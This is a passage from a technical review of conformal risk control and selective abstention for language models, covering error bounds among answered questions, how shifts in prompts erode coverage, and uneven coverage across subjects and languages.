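With 800 calibration questions and α = 0.10, the rule allows up to 79 wrong answers. With 15 questions and α = 0.05, even zero wrong answers give 1/16, or 6.25%, which is above α, so the system declines everything, as happened in the experiments at that sample size. The rule is an instance of conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to losses that never increase as the threshold tightens. Under exchangeability, it keeps the expected share of prompts with wrong answers at or below α, averaged over calibration sets.

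They tested it with the first generation of Google's Gemini Pro on 4,000 Temporal Sequences questions, which ask when a person could have visited a place, and on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. When answers were long, agreement was a much better score than the probability of the answer's text. On Temporal Sequences, with a 5% limit and 3,200 calibration questions, the system declined 33% of questions when it measured agreement by the expected number of matches and 61% when it used text probability. On TriviaQA, with a 10% limit, it declined 54% of questions using text probability, which was slightly better than the 65% it declined using the expected number of matches.

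Agreement among samples cannot identify an error that the model repeats every time. When the system counted whole matches on TriviaQA, the 10% limit made it decline every question once the calibration set had at least 300 questions. This implies that all ten samples agreed with a wrong answer on more than 10% of all questions.

### Wrong answers among all prompts and among answered prompts

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues bound the share of all prompts that receive a wrong answer. A user who has just received an answer needs a different number, the error among answered questions. The two are related by a simple formula:

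error among answered = share of all prompts with a wrong answer / answer rate

If a service answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer, but half of the answers are wrong. Declining more questions can never raise the share of all questions answered wrongly, because it adds no errors and the total number of questions stays the same. The error rate among answered questions can rise, because the number of answers shrinks too. It rises when the declined questions have a lower error rate than those still answered.

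Suppose we rank 1,000 questions by how certain the model is of its answers. The model often repeats a common myth on the top 100 and gets 20 of them wrong. It gets 25 of the next 500 wrong and 120 of the last 400.

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Wrong answers among all 1,000 | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 165 | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| The 600 most certain | 45 | 4.5% | 7.5% |
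| The 100 most certain | 20 | 2.0% | 20.0% |

The strictest threshold gives the best result by one measure and the worst by the other. The experiments with Gemini Pro showed a similar pattern. The next table uses the expected number of matches and the largest calibration sets. Its first two columns of results are averages from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, and its last column is calculated from the formula.

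| Data set and limit | Wrong answers among all prompts | Abstention rate | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20.5% |

On Temporal Sequences, tightening the limit nearly halved the error rate among answered questions. On TriviaQA, it made the system decline over five times as many questions, yet the error rate among those it still answered rose from 16.0% to 20.5%. That rise could be chance, since the test set of about 200 questions left only about 70 answers and 14 errors at the stricter limit of 10%. Even so, the error rate was about twice what a user would expect if they took the limit as the chance of a wrong answer. Ranking the trivia answers by text probability worked better at this limit, with an error rate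 of about 14% among answered questions.

Claim filtering has the same ambiguity because empty responses count as true. If 10% of filtered responses contain a false claim and 40% are empty, one in six non-empty responses contains a false claim.

### Bounding the error among answered questions

The simple counting rule requires a loss that never increases as the threshold tightens. It does not work for the error rate among answered questions, which can increase. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use a confidence bound instead. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the calibration questions the system would answer (n) and how many of those answers are wrong (k). For a given n, if the cases are independent draws, k follows a binomial distribution whose success probability is the true error rate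 among answered questions.

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the error rate u at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly δ:

P( Binomial(n, u) ≤ k ) = δ

Equivalently, u is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k+1, n−k) distribution. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the true error rate exceeds u in at most a fraction δ of calibration sets.

Suppose that at one threshold the system answers 200 calibration questions and gets 10 wrong, an observed error rate of 5%. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the true error rate is 8.3%, so the threshold meets a 10% target. A stricter threshold with 2 errors in 40 answers has the same observed error rate, but it misses the target because its upper bound is 14.9%. Even with no errors, meeting a 10% target requires at least 29 answers, and meeting a 5% target requires at least 59.

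A simpler alternative, the Hoeffding bound, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error. For 10 errors in 200 answers this gives 13.7%, far above the Clopper–Pearson value. Hoeffding's formula also works for losses other than right or wrong, but its higher bound makes the model abstain more often.

The developer wants the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions. As with the threshold combinations for answer sets, testing many candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. A safe correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates, K. The probability that any of the bounds is too low is then at most δ, however the tests are related.

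With 20 candidates, δ/K is 0.0025, which raises the upper bound for 10 errors in 200 answers from 8.3% to 10.9%, so the threshold no longer meets a 10% target. The candidates must also be chosen without looking at the calibration labels.

Testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure avoids the correction, as in Learn then Test. The order needs a sensible starting point, because a threshold with only one answered question always fails. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with δ/K, but they use the uncorrected δ in their experiments and cite fixed-order testing as the reason. However, their published algorithm goes through all the calibration scores and keeps the last threshold that passes, rather than stopping at the first failure, so neither their proof nor the fixed-order argument covers it as written.

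The experiments used seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The uncertainty score was semantic entropy, which is low when most of ten sampled answers have the same meaning. The table shows results for four of these models on TriviaQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound, averaged over the random splits in which the search found a threshold.

| Model | Error if it answers everything | 10% target: answer rate | 10% target: error among answered | 5% target: answer rate | 5% target: error among answered | 5% target: splits with a threshold |
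|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 100 of 100 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 93.7% | 9.0% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 100 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 51.7% | 8.6% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 66 of 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 56.7% | 8.6% | 29.9% | 5.7% | 1 of 100 |

Average error stayed below the target wherever the search usually succeeded. The share of answers lost to a stricter target depends heavily on the model. Lowering the target from 10% to 5% removed about a quarter of LLaMA-3.1-8B's answers and more than half of Qwen2.5-3B's.

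The Vicuna-7B results show a gap in the guarantee. The theorem counts a calibration set with no passing threshold as a success, so it bounds the chance that the search returns a bad threshold, but not the chance that a threshold is bad given that one was returned. If a target is barely achievable, the few calibration sets that yield a threshold may do so mostly by luck. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Vicuna-13B obtained a threshold for a 5% error target in only 14 of 100 splits, and its error rate on answered questions averaged 5.5% in those splits. A developer who draws new calibration data until a threshold passes would lose the guarantee entirely.

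The correctness labels may also be too lenient. Dong and Shinnou counted a trivia answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. By this rule, a 3-billion-parameter model was right on its first attempt about 84% of the time. By Azizi's rule, the larger Qwen3-8B gave at least one correct answer in 50 attempts for only about 80% of TriviaQA questions. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that the similarity rule accepts many wrong answers. If so, the true error among answered questions is higher than the table shows.

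Using a confidence bound leaves a margin below the target error rate, so the system declines some questions it could have answered. Lin and Dong (2026) reduce this margin in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*. They rewrite the condition "the error rate among answered questions is at most α" as "the number of wrong answers minus α times the number of answers is at most zero". A correct answer lowers this total by α, and a wrong one raises it by 1 − α. Their rule picks the loosest threshold such that the total is below zero by a small margin at that threshold and at every stricter one.

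With a 15% target, 1,000 calibration questions and 400 answers, this rule allows 59 errors, while a Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence allows fewer than 50. The rule's guarantee is only asymptotic. The error approaches the permitted range as the calibration set grows, but there is no stated bound for a set of a given size.

Lin and Dong tested the method on CoQA (conversational questions) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions), using LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With a target error of 15%, the average error among answered questions was 14.3% on CoQA and 13.8% on MedMCQA, and the answer rates were 46.2% and 58.7%. These rates were 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points higher than with a Hoeffding bound. A developer could probably get part of this gain from the Clopper–Pearson bound while keeping a finite-sample guarantee. The average error on CoQA is less than a percentage point below the target,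 so a slightly harder mix of questions could push it above 15%.

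## How does a change of prompts move coverage, set size and abstention?

After calibration, a service applies the same threshold to every prompt. If users start sending different prompts, the scores change but the threshold doesn't, so coverage, set size and the abstention rate can all change. A developer can observe set size and abstention without knowing any correct answers, but coverage can change even when neither of them does.

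### What a developer can measure without labels

Let s(x, y) be the nonconformity score of candidate answer y for prompt x, and let q be the threshold. The answer set holds every candidate that scores at most q. If X is a prompt from the service's current users and Y is its correct answer, then

coverage = P( s(X, Y) ≤ q )

average set size = E[ number of candidates y with s(X, y) ≤ q ]

The coverage formula contains Y, so a developer needs the correct answer to each new prompt to compute it. The set-size formula doesn't, so the developer can run the model on the new prompts, count the candidates that pass the threshold for each one and average the counts. *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth, 2023) derives an exact expression for this average over calibration sets. The expression uses labels only to compute the calibration scores, which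 determine the threshold. For the new prompts, it uses the scores of all candidates, regardless of which one is correct.

A system that can abstain has a similar pair of quantities. Let u(x) be the model's uncertainty about its answer to prompt x, and suppose the system answers when u(x) is at most t. Then

abstention rate = P( u(X) > t )

error among answered = P( the answer is wrong and u(X) ≤ t ) / P( u(X) ≤ t )

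*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses these definitions for image classifiers, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses them for language models. Only the error rate requires labels. Error rates can differ greatly at the same answer rate. At a 20% answer rate, Qwen had an error rate of 9.8% on the English exam, while Mariya measured 35.4% on the Arabic exam, which has different questions.

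### Four changes under one threshold

Suppose a service answers multiple-choice questions with four options and uses the score 1 − p. Its users send two kinds of prompt. On "clear" prompts, the model gives the options probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. On "unsure" prompts, it gives them 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. In the calibration data, 75% of prompts are clear, and each option is correct as often as its probability implies.

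We set the threshold q to the exact 90% quantile of the calibration scores to leave out sampling error. The correct option scores 0.10 on 67.5% of the prompts, 0.60 on 10%, 0.70 on 7.5% and 0.80 on 5%. These shares add up to 90%, so q = 0.80, and the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.20. Clear prompts get a set of one option and unsure prompts a set of three. Each kind of set contains the correct answer 90% of the time, and the average size is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5.

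A second version of the service gives a single answer when the top probability is at least 0.50 and declines otherwise. It therefore answers the clear prompts, with a 10% error rate, and declines the unsure ones. The table shows how both versions perform when the prompts change but the thresholds stay fixed.

| Prompts in use | Average set size | Coverage | Abstention rate | Error among answered |
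|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 1.5 | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| (a) Unsure prompts grow from 25% to 75% of the total | 2.5 | 90% | 75% | 10% |
| (b) The model's top answer is right on only 60% of clear prompts | 1.5 | 67.5% | 25% | 40% |
| (c) Prompts that look clear, but on which the top answer is right only 60% of the time, replace all unsure prompts | 1.0 | 82.5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| (d) Unsure prompts grow to 75%, and their sets contain the correct answer only 70% of the time | 2.5 | 75% | 75% | 10% |

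In case (a), users ask harder questions and the model's probabilities reflect the difficulty. The sets grow by two-thirds and abstention triples, but coverage stays the same because it is equal for the two kinds of prompt. As in the earlier example of groups A and B, a new mix of prompts changes coverage only if the groups' coverage differs, but it changes average set size whenever their set sizes differ.

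Case (b) could arise when a new treatment guideline makes many of the model's confident answers wrong. Coverage falls by 22.5 percentage points and the error rate among answered questions quadruples, while set size and abstention stay the same. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) reports a similar pattern for image classifiers on corrupted photographs. Coverage fell from 58.7% at medium corruption to 29.8% at maximum corruption, while sets averaged 3.3 labels at both levels.

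Case (c) is more misleading, because a developer who monitored only set size and abstention would think the service had improved. Users have moved to a topic on which the model is often wrong but still assigns 90% probability to one option. The sets shrink to a single answer and the system stops declining questions, even though errors have become more common.

Of the four cases, only (d) combines larger sets with lower coverage. The version that abstains is not harmed, because it declines all the prompts on which coverage fell. The share of all users who receive a wrong answer from it drops from 7.5% to 2.5% because it answers fewer questions. A shift that breaks the guarantee for answer sets can therefore leave an abstention guarantee intact.

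### Why better monitoring does not solve the problem

Cases (a) and (d) differ only in which options are correct, so the prompts and the model's outputs can be identical in both. A developer therefore couldn't tell them apart even by tracking the full distribution of set sizes, the model's probabilities or the text of the prompts as well as the average set size. The same is true of case (b) and the original calibration data.

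At a fixed threshold and without further assumptions, unlabelled prompts show only that coverage is at least the share of prompts whose set contains every option and at most the share whose set is not empty. In all four cases, every set contains some options and leaves out others, so these limits are 0% and 100%. Correia and Louizos use the same idea to bound the loss of coverage averaged over all target levels. They take the lowest and highest candidate scores for each prompt, since the correct answer's score must lie between them. They acknowledge that the bounds can be loose.

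They also try a narrower range for coverage, which they get by replacing the unknown correct answer with a random option. If the option is drawn uniformly, the probability that it falls in the set is the set's size divided by the number of options. In case (d), that is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. If the option is drawn from the model's own probabilities, the probability is the total that the model gives to the set, which is 90%. The true coverage in case (d) is 75%, within this range. In case (c), the range is 25% to 90%, and the true coverage is 82.5%.

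Correia and Louizos found that the correct answers' scores usually lay between these two extremes in their data, but this isn't guaranteed, because a model that repeats a common misconception can do worse than a random guess. The upper end of the range is 90% in all four cases, so a developer who trusted the model's probabilities would always conclude that coverage had not fallen.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result for accuracy in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a developer knows the exact old distribution of prompts and correct answers, and the exact new distribution of prompts. The developer still can't determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new prompts without assuming enough about the shift to fix how those prompts relate to their correct answers. The result also applies to coverage,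 because coverage equals accuracy when every set holds only the model's top answer.

An invented example shows how two plausible assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. A model must decide whether a patient has an ear infection or a build-up of earwax. Each is the correct answer for half of the calibration prompts. Of the infection prompts, 90% mention pain, compared with 30% of the earwax prompts, or 60% overall. The model answers "infection" when the prompt mentions pain and "earwax" when it does not, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80%.

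Later, 84% of prompts mention pain. There are at least two possible explanations.

- Infections have become more common and now account for 90% of cases, while each condition has the same symptoms as before. This is label shift, a change in how often each answer is correct. Accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.
- More people with pain are using the service, but a prompt that mentions pain is as likely as before to come from someone with an infection (75%), and one that doesn't is as likely to be about earwax (87.5%). This is covariate shift. Accuracy falls to 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%.

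The unlabelled prompts are the same under both explanations. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift. Estimates can still be useful when their assumptions hold. In Garg and colleagues' tests, the method they propose was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

A developer could instead make the sets large enough to be safe under every plausible explanation. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct two situations with identical unlabelled data that need different thresholds. They prove that any rule that reaches the target coverage for each possible answer in both situations without labels must return larger sets than necessary in one of them. Collecting more unlabelled prompts does not help. Requiring the target for each answer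 separately is stricter than requiring it on average. The result does not apply if the developer can assume covariate shift, label shift or some other link between the old and new data.

Even restoring average coverage can require much larger sets. In case (b), suppose that when the top answer to a clear prompt is wrong, the other three options are correct in proportion to their probabilities. A single threshold must then rise to 0.97 to restore coverage of at least 90%, and the sets would hold 3.25 of the four options on average. If nothing had changed, the same threshold would give users sets more than twice as large as they needed, with coverage of 98.5%.

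### How far coverage can fall

If the prompts change only a little, coverage should not fall far. Statisticians can measure the size of the change with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. When there are finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome.

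Coverage is the probability that the correct answer scores at most the threshold q. If the old and new distributions of the correct answer's score are a distance d apart, no event's probability differs by more than d between them, so coverage can fall by at most d. Correia and Louizos show that this limit also holds when the threshold comes from a random calibration set.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound. It allows the calibration cases to differ from one another and to be dependent. The developer can also give each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and compute the threshold from the weighted scores. The bound is

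coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × d_TV(S, Sⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

Here S is the list of the n calibration scores followed by the score of the new prompt's correct answer. Sⁱ is the same list with the i-th calibration score and the new score swapped, and d_TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. If the scores are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the bound reduces to the original guarantee. Setting all weights to 1 gives a bound for ordinary split conformal prediction.

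If all cases are independent and the old and new score distributions are a distance d apart, each swap distance is at most 2d − d². This limit is roughly double d because a swap affects two positions in the list. The next table applies both limits to the four cases. It assumes that the relative chances of being correct stay the same among options inside a set and among options outside it.

| Change | Distance d between old and new scores | Lowest coverage allowed by d alone | Lowest coverage allowed by the swap bound | Actual coverage |
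|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) More unsure prompts | 0.50 | 40% | 15% | 90% |
| (b) Clear prompts less reliable | 0.225 | 67.5% | 50% | 67.5% |
| (c) Misleadingly clear prompts | 0.25 | 65% | 46% | 82.5% |
| (d) More unsure prompts, less reliable | 0.50 | 40% | 15% | 75% |

In case (b), coverage falls by the full distance, so the simpler limit cannot be improved in general. But a large distance does not always mean a large loss of coverage. Cases (a) and (d) have the same distance, yet only (d) loses coverage. Much of the distance in case (a) comes from correct answers whose scores rise from 0.10 to between 0.60 and 0.80, which is still within the threshold.

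The distance doesn't show whether coverage will rise or fall either. Barber and colleagues prove a matching upper bound on coverage and note that, without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether coverage will be too high or too low. Coverage falls if correct answers become harder to predict and rises if they become easier.

The weights let a developer rely more on calibration cases that resemble the new prompts. Suppose a calibration set has 900 exam questions with a swap distance of 0.30 and 100 real user prompts with a swap distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the possible loss of coverage is 27 percentage points. Giving the exam questions a weight of 0.1 reduces it to 15 points, but the effective sample size drops from 1,000 to about 330. With zero weight on every case, the bound on the loss is zero because every answer set then contains every candidate. Barber and colleagues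 suggest that a rough idea of which cases are most relevant is usually enough to choose weights, but computing the bound requires the swap distances.

A small change in prompts can raise the error rate of a system that abstains by more than it can lower the coverage of answer sets. If a fraction d of all prompts go from receiving a right answer to receiving a wrong one, the error rate among answered questions rises by d divided by the answer rate. For a system that answers 20% of questions, a change that affects 5% of all prompts can raise this error rate by 25 percentage points. A change of the same size could lower the coverage of answer sets by at most five points.

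### Changes in prompts and changes in scores

The bound depends on the scores of correct answers, so even a large change in the prompts may leave coverage unchanged. Suppose a service calibrated in English receives only isiZulu prompts. The total variation distance between the old and new prompt distributions is 1, because the event "the prompt is in English" goes from certain to impossible, and a bound based on the prompts would allow coverage to fall to zero. But if correct answers had the same distribution of scores in both languages, the distance between the score distributions would be 0 and coverage would not change.

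The distance between scores is never larger than the distance between the full data (prompts with their correct answers), because any event defined by the scores is also an event in the full data. Barber and colleagues show that it can be much smaller. In one of their examples, a regression on data that vary over time, the distance between prediction errors shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while the distance between the data does not.

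The reverse can also happen. In case (b), the new prompts look exactly like the old ones, but many correct answers have different scores.

Lin and colleagues try to connect the two kinds of change by representing each prompt as an embedding and assuming that prompts with similar embeddings have similar distributions of the correct answer's score. Under this assumption and some independence conditions, coverage stays near its target if the most heavily weighted calibration prompts are close to the new prompt, even if they come from another subject.

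In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) derive a similar result for streams of prompts. They measure prompt drift, D, as the weighted average distance between the embedding of the current prompt and those of earlier prompts. At a fixed target level, the probability of missing the target exceeds α by at most 2ΛD, where Λ is the fastest rate at which the score distribution can change as the embedding moves. A developer can compute D from the prompts alone, but Λ is unknown. With D = 0.2, the excess could be as large as 4 percentage points if Λ is 0.1, or 40 points if Λ is 1. Opoku and Banahene therefore describe the bound as showing how the excess scales, not as a certificate that a developer could compute.

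Λ is hard to find because labelled calibration prompts show only how quickly scores change among familiar prompts, and the rate may be higher elsewhere. For example, "ear pain with fever" and "ear pain without fever" may have almost the same embedding but need different answers.

Lin and colleagues point out that a developer also cannot estimate the distances in Barber and colleagues' bound without knowing the new prompt's correct answer, because the distances depend on that answer's score. A developer who has correct answers for some new prompts has little need for the bound, because they can estimate coverage directly by counting how many answer sets contain the correct answer. With 100 labelled prompts from real users, this estimate has a standard error of three percentage points if the true coverage is 90%.

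## How much coverage do answer sets lose in a new subject or language?

Researchers can measure the loss of coverage on benchmarks because, unlike a developer's unlabelled prompts, benchmark questions come with correct answers. At least two studies of exam questions have computed a threshold on one subject, applied it to another and counted how many answer sets contained the correct answer. The evidence on languages is less direct, because researchers have usually given each language its own threshold or calibrated on several languages together.

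### From one exam subject to another

Kumar and colleagues had LLaMA-13B answer four-option questions from 16 subjects of MMLU, a collection of exams. Coverage was close to the 90% target when calibration and test questions came from the same subject, but it was only about 83% on business ethics when the threshold was calibrated on high school computer science. Coverage stayed closer to the target when thresholds were exchanged among clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology, which have related content and similar model accuracy. With each subject's own threshold, answer sets in these three subjects averaged 3.2 to 3.3 options. Averages across all 16 subjects ranged from 2.4 in marketing to 3.7 in formal logic.

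The 83% could be partly due to chance. Each subject had at least 100 questions, and if these two had about that many, measured coverage would have a standard deviation of roughly four points from chance. Kumar and colleagues averaged over 100 random splits, but this hardly reduces the error because every split draws on the same questions. Even with no real difference between the subjects, a result of 83% or lower would then occur about one time in twenty, and 16 subjects form 240 ordered pairs. The prompts also named their subject and included an example question from it, so the wording changed along with the subject.

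Lin and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment as a baseline for a correction they propose. They used 10,000 MMLU questions from 17 subjects, each with six options, and 16 open-weight models from nine families, including Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma. They calibrated on each subject and tested on each of the others, which gives 272 ordered pairs of subjects per model. Subjects average about 590 questions, so chance contributes a standard deviation of only about two points in coverage.

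Every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%. Coverage also fell short with a second nonconformity score, which sums the probabilities of all options the model ranks above the candidate. Lin and colleagues published these results only as plots, so the typical loss can't be given to the nearest percentage point.

For several models, coverage was below 90% even in the median pair. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ordinary threshold under-covered in more than half of the pairs, but the low end of the range is a better measure of lost coverage than the median. Suppose a model needs a threshold of 0.70 to cover 90% of biology questions and 0.80 to cover 90% of accounting questions. The biology threshold is too strict for accounting and covers less than 90% of its questions, while the accounting threshold covers more than 90% of biology questions and gives users larger sets than necessary.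 Apart from ties and sampling error, coverage between any two subjects falls short in exactly one direction. About half of the 272 pairs must therefore be below the target, and the median has to be close to 90% however low coverage falls in the worst pairs.

By the same argument, calibrating on the harder of two subjects generally protects coverage in the easier one but makes the sets larger. A subject is harder in this sense if its correct answers tend to get higher nonconformity scores, which usually, but not always, goes with lower accuracy.

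All 16 models date from 2023 and 2024. A current model might lose less coverage between these subjects because it is more accurate in all of them. The experiment also used only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't measure the loss for free-text answers, where a new subject can lower the share of questions for which any sampled answer is correct.

### A mixed calibration set and a narrower audience

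A shift toward one subject can reduce coverage even if the calibration set includes that subject. In the Arabic exam that Mariya used, Qwen's coverage ranged from 78% to 96% by subject under one threshold for the whole exam. Surgery was lowest, at 78.3% of 128 questions. Chance would give a standard deviation of about 2.7 points for that many questions, so the shortfall is more than four standard deviations, which is too large to be chance even for the worst of the exam's 19 specialties. A service that calibrated on the whole exam and then received mostly surgery questions would have coverage near 78%.

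*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a smaller loss for sets of possible next tokens instead of whole answers. The method's settings came from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. On text from Wikipedia articles, coverage fell from 89.7% to 88.4% and the average set grew from 4.3 to 6.7 tokens.

Recalibrating on the Wikipedia text gave 90.1% coverage with sets of 5.9 tokens. A new threshold alone cannot both raise coverage and shrink sets on the same text, because loosening it only adds tokens. Recalibration presumably also changed how the method computes its scores, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reusing the old threshold.

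### When the model changes as well

Some developers train a model on one field after another, which is called continual domain pretraining. This changes the model's scores even for prompts that stay the same, and the model may forget some of what it learned earlier. Users may also ask about any of the fields, in unknown proportions. Zhou and Cheng (2025) study this situation for open-ended questions in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*.

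Zhou and Cheng divided TriviaQA into five domains and computed the distribution of scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in each. The quantiles that would serve as thresholds differed between domains, so a single threshold would be too strict for some domains and too loose for others, and overall coverage would depend on the mix of questions.

Their approach is to keep some labelled questions from every domain, score them with the latest version of the model and estimate the new mix from unlabelled questions. The system assigns each question to the domain whose average embedding is most similar. Some assignments will be wrong, but the labelled questions show how often. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of questions from domain i that the system assigns to domain j, then

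number assigned to domain j = Σᵢ (true number from domain i) × Pᵢⱼ

The developer solves these equations for the true number of questions in each domain. Suppose the system assigns 90% of medical questions and 20% of legal questions to the medical domain. If it assigns 620 of 1,000 new questions there, the number of medical questions m satisfies 0.9m + 0.2(1,000 − m) = 620, so m is 600. The developer can then weight the calibration questions so that medical ones make up 60% of the total weight.

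This correction only accounts for changes in the mix of known domains. A domain with no stored questions has no equation and gets no weight. The correction also assumes that old and new questions within a domain are exchangeable. If medical questions changed from exam terms to everyday language, that assumption would be violated, but the estimated mix would stay the same.

### Separate thresholds for English and Arabic

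Mariya calibrated Qwen separately on the English and Arabic exams, so coverage met its targets in both, but the answer sets needed to meet them differed in size. The table gives the results with rescaled probabilities.

| Qwen, 90% target | English exam | Arabic exam |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top answer | 56% | 43% |
| Average share of options in the set | 63% | 78% |
| Sets with one option | 23% | 5% |
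| Sets with every option | 25% | 40% |

An Arabic speaker would thus have received a single answer about 5% of the time and a set containing every option 40% of the time. The exams are not translations of each other, so language may not be the cause of these differences. Mariya also never applied a threshold from one exam to the other.

### One threshold for 51 languages

A better comparison uses the same prompts in every language. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests in English and 50 translations. The model chooses which of 59 things the user wants, such as setting an alarm or playing music. They sent 150 requests in each language to gpt-6-luna, a recent OpenAI model that returns a probability for every option, and kept the list of options in English.

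For the answer sets, they pooled half of the requests in all 51 languages, computed one threshold at a 90% target and tested it on the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits and also computed a separate threshold for each language. In each split, a request was in the same half in every language.

Under the pooled threshold, coverage averaged 91% across the 51 languages but was below 90% in 16 of them. Khmer had the lowest coverage, at 84%. The table shows English and six of the languages below 90%.

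| Language | Coverage, pooled threshold | Coverage, own threshold | One-option sets, pooled threshold | One-option sets, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 91% | 53% | 56% |
| Welsh | 89% | 93% | 33% | 18% |
| Amharic | 89% | 93% | 35% | 20% |
| Albanian | 89% | 93% | 33% | 19% |
| Swahili | 87% | 95% | 27% | 7% |
| Javanese | 86% | 96% | 22% | 5% |
| Khmer | 84% | 94% | 30% | 8% |

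Sampling error alone could explain why 16 of the 51 languages measured below 90% coverage. With 150 requests per language, measured coverage has a standard deviation of more than two points, so about 17 languages would measure below 90% even if true coverage were 91% in every language. There is better evidence from a separate sample of 1,000 requests, in which the six languages in the lower rows of the table were among the seven on which the model was least accurate. That overlap is unlikely to arise by chance, so at least some of the shortfall is probably real.

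The results were similar on XNLI, a three-option test of whether one sentence follows from another. The pooled threshold missed the target in 7 of 15 languages.

Separate thresholds restored coverage but made many sets less useful. In Swahili, the share of requests with a single answer fell from 27% to 7%. In one language, the average set held 21.5 of the 59 options, compared with 3.0 in English. The sets are this large partly because gpt-6-luna reports probabilities rounded to two decimals. With 75 calibration requests, the threshold is the 69th smallest score, so expected coverage without ties would be 69/76, or 90.8%. Rounding creates many ties, which raise coverage above that level and enlarge the sets. In one split, 42 of the 51 thresholds admitted every option with a probability of at least 0.01.

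Coverage can fall further when a model knows a language poorly. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) sorted African news and tweets with a simple classifier based on word frequencies, not a language model. Yao and colleagues report that the study's pooled threshold reached its 90% target on average but covered only 77.5% of Somali news. The classifier had never seen Oromo or Tigrinya, yet it gave a single label to 9% of the Oromo tweets and 17% of the Tigrinya tweets. Only 34% and 38% of those labels were correct, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. With a separate threshold, the system passed about 95% of the tweets in these two languages to a person.

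A language model usually has some knowledge of a language, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to an estimate for a current chatbot. *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) had already reported uneven coverage across language pairs for intervals that predict translation quality.

### What an English threshold would do elsewhere

No published study appears to calibrate answer sets on English prompts alone and then measure coverage on translations of the same prompts. With the pooled threshold, coverage was 93% on English requests, above the 90% target, so a threshold calibrated on English alone would be stricter. A stricter threshold can only remove options from a set, so apart from sampling error, coverage with an English threshold would be at most 84% in Khmer, 86% in Javanese and 87% in Swahili. How far below those limits it would fall is unknown.

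Yao and colleagues tested this directly for a system that abstains. They chose the lowest probability cut-off that kept errors to at most 5% of answered English requests, then applied it in all 51 languages. Over 200 random splits, the error rate among answered requests exceeded 5% in 69% of cases, compared with 47% when each language had its own cut-off. A figure near half is normal for this rule because it allows errors right up to the 5% limit.

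The effect was larger on XNLI. With the English cut-off, the error rate among answered questions was 9% in English and higher in all 14 other languages, ranging from 11% to 29% (Turkish). Each rate is based on only about 40 to 65 answers, so the ranking of individual languages is uncertain.

In one example, a user asks for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, and gpt-6-luna picks the correct option in all three languages, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. The correct option's nonconformity score is one minus its probability, which gives 0.02, 0.48 and 0.70. All three answer sets contain the correct option at a threshold of 0.80, but at 0.60 the Javanese set is empty, even though the model's first choice was right.

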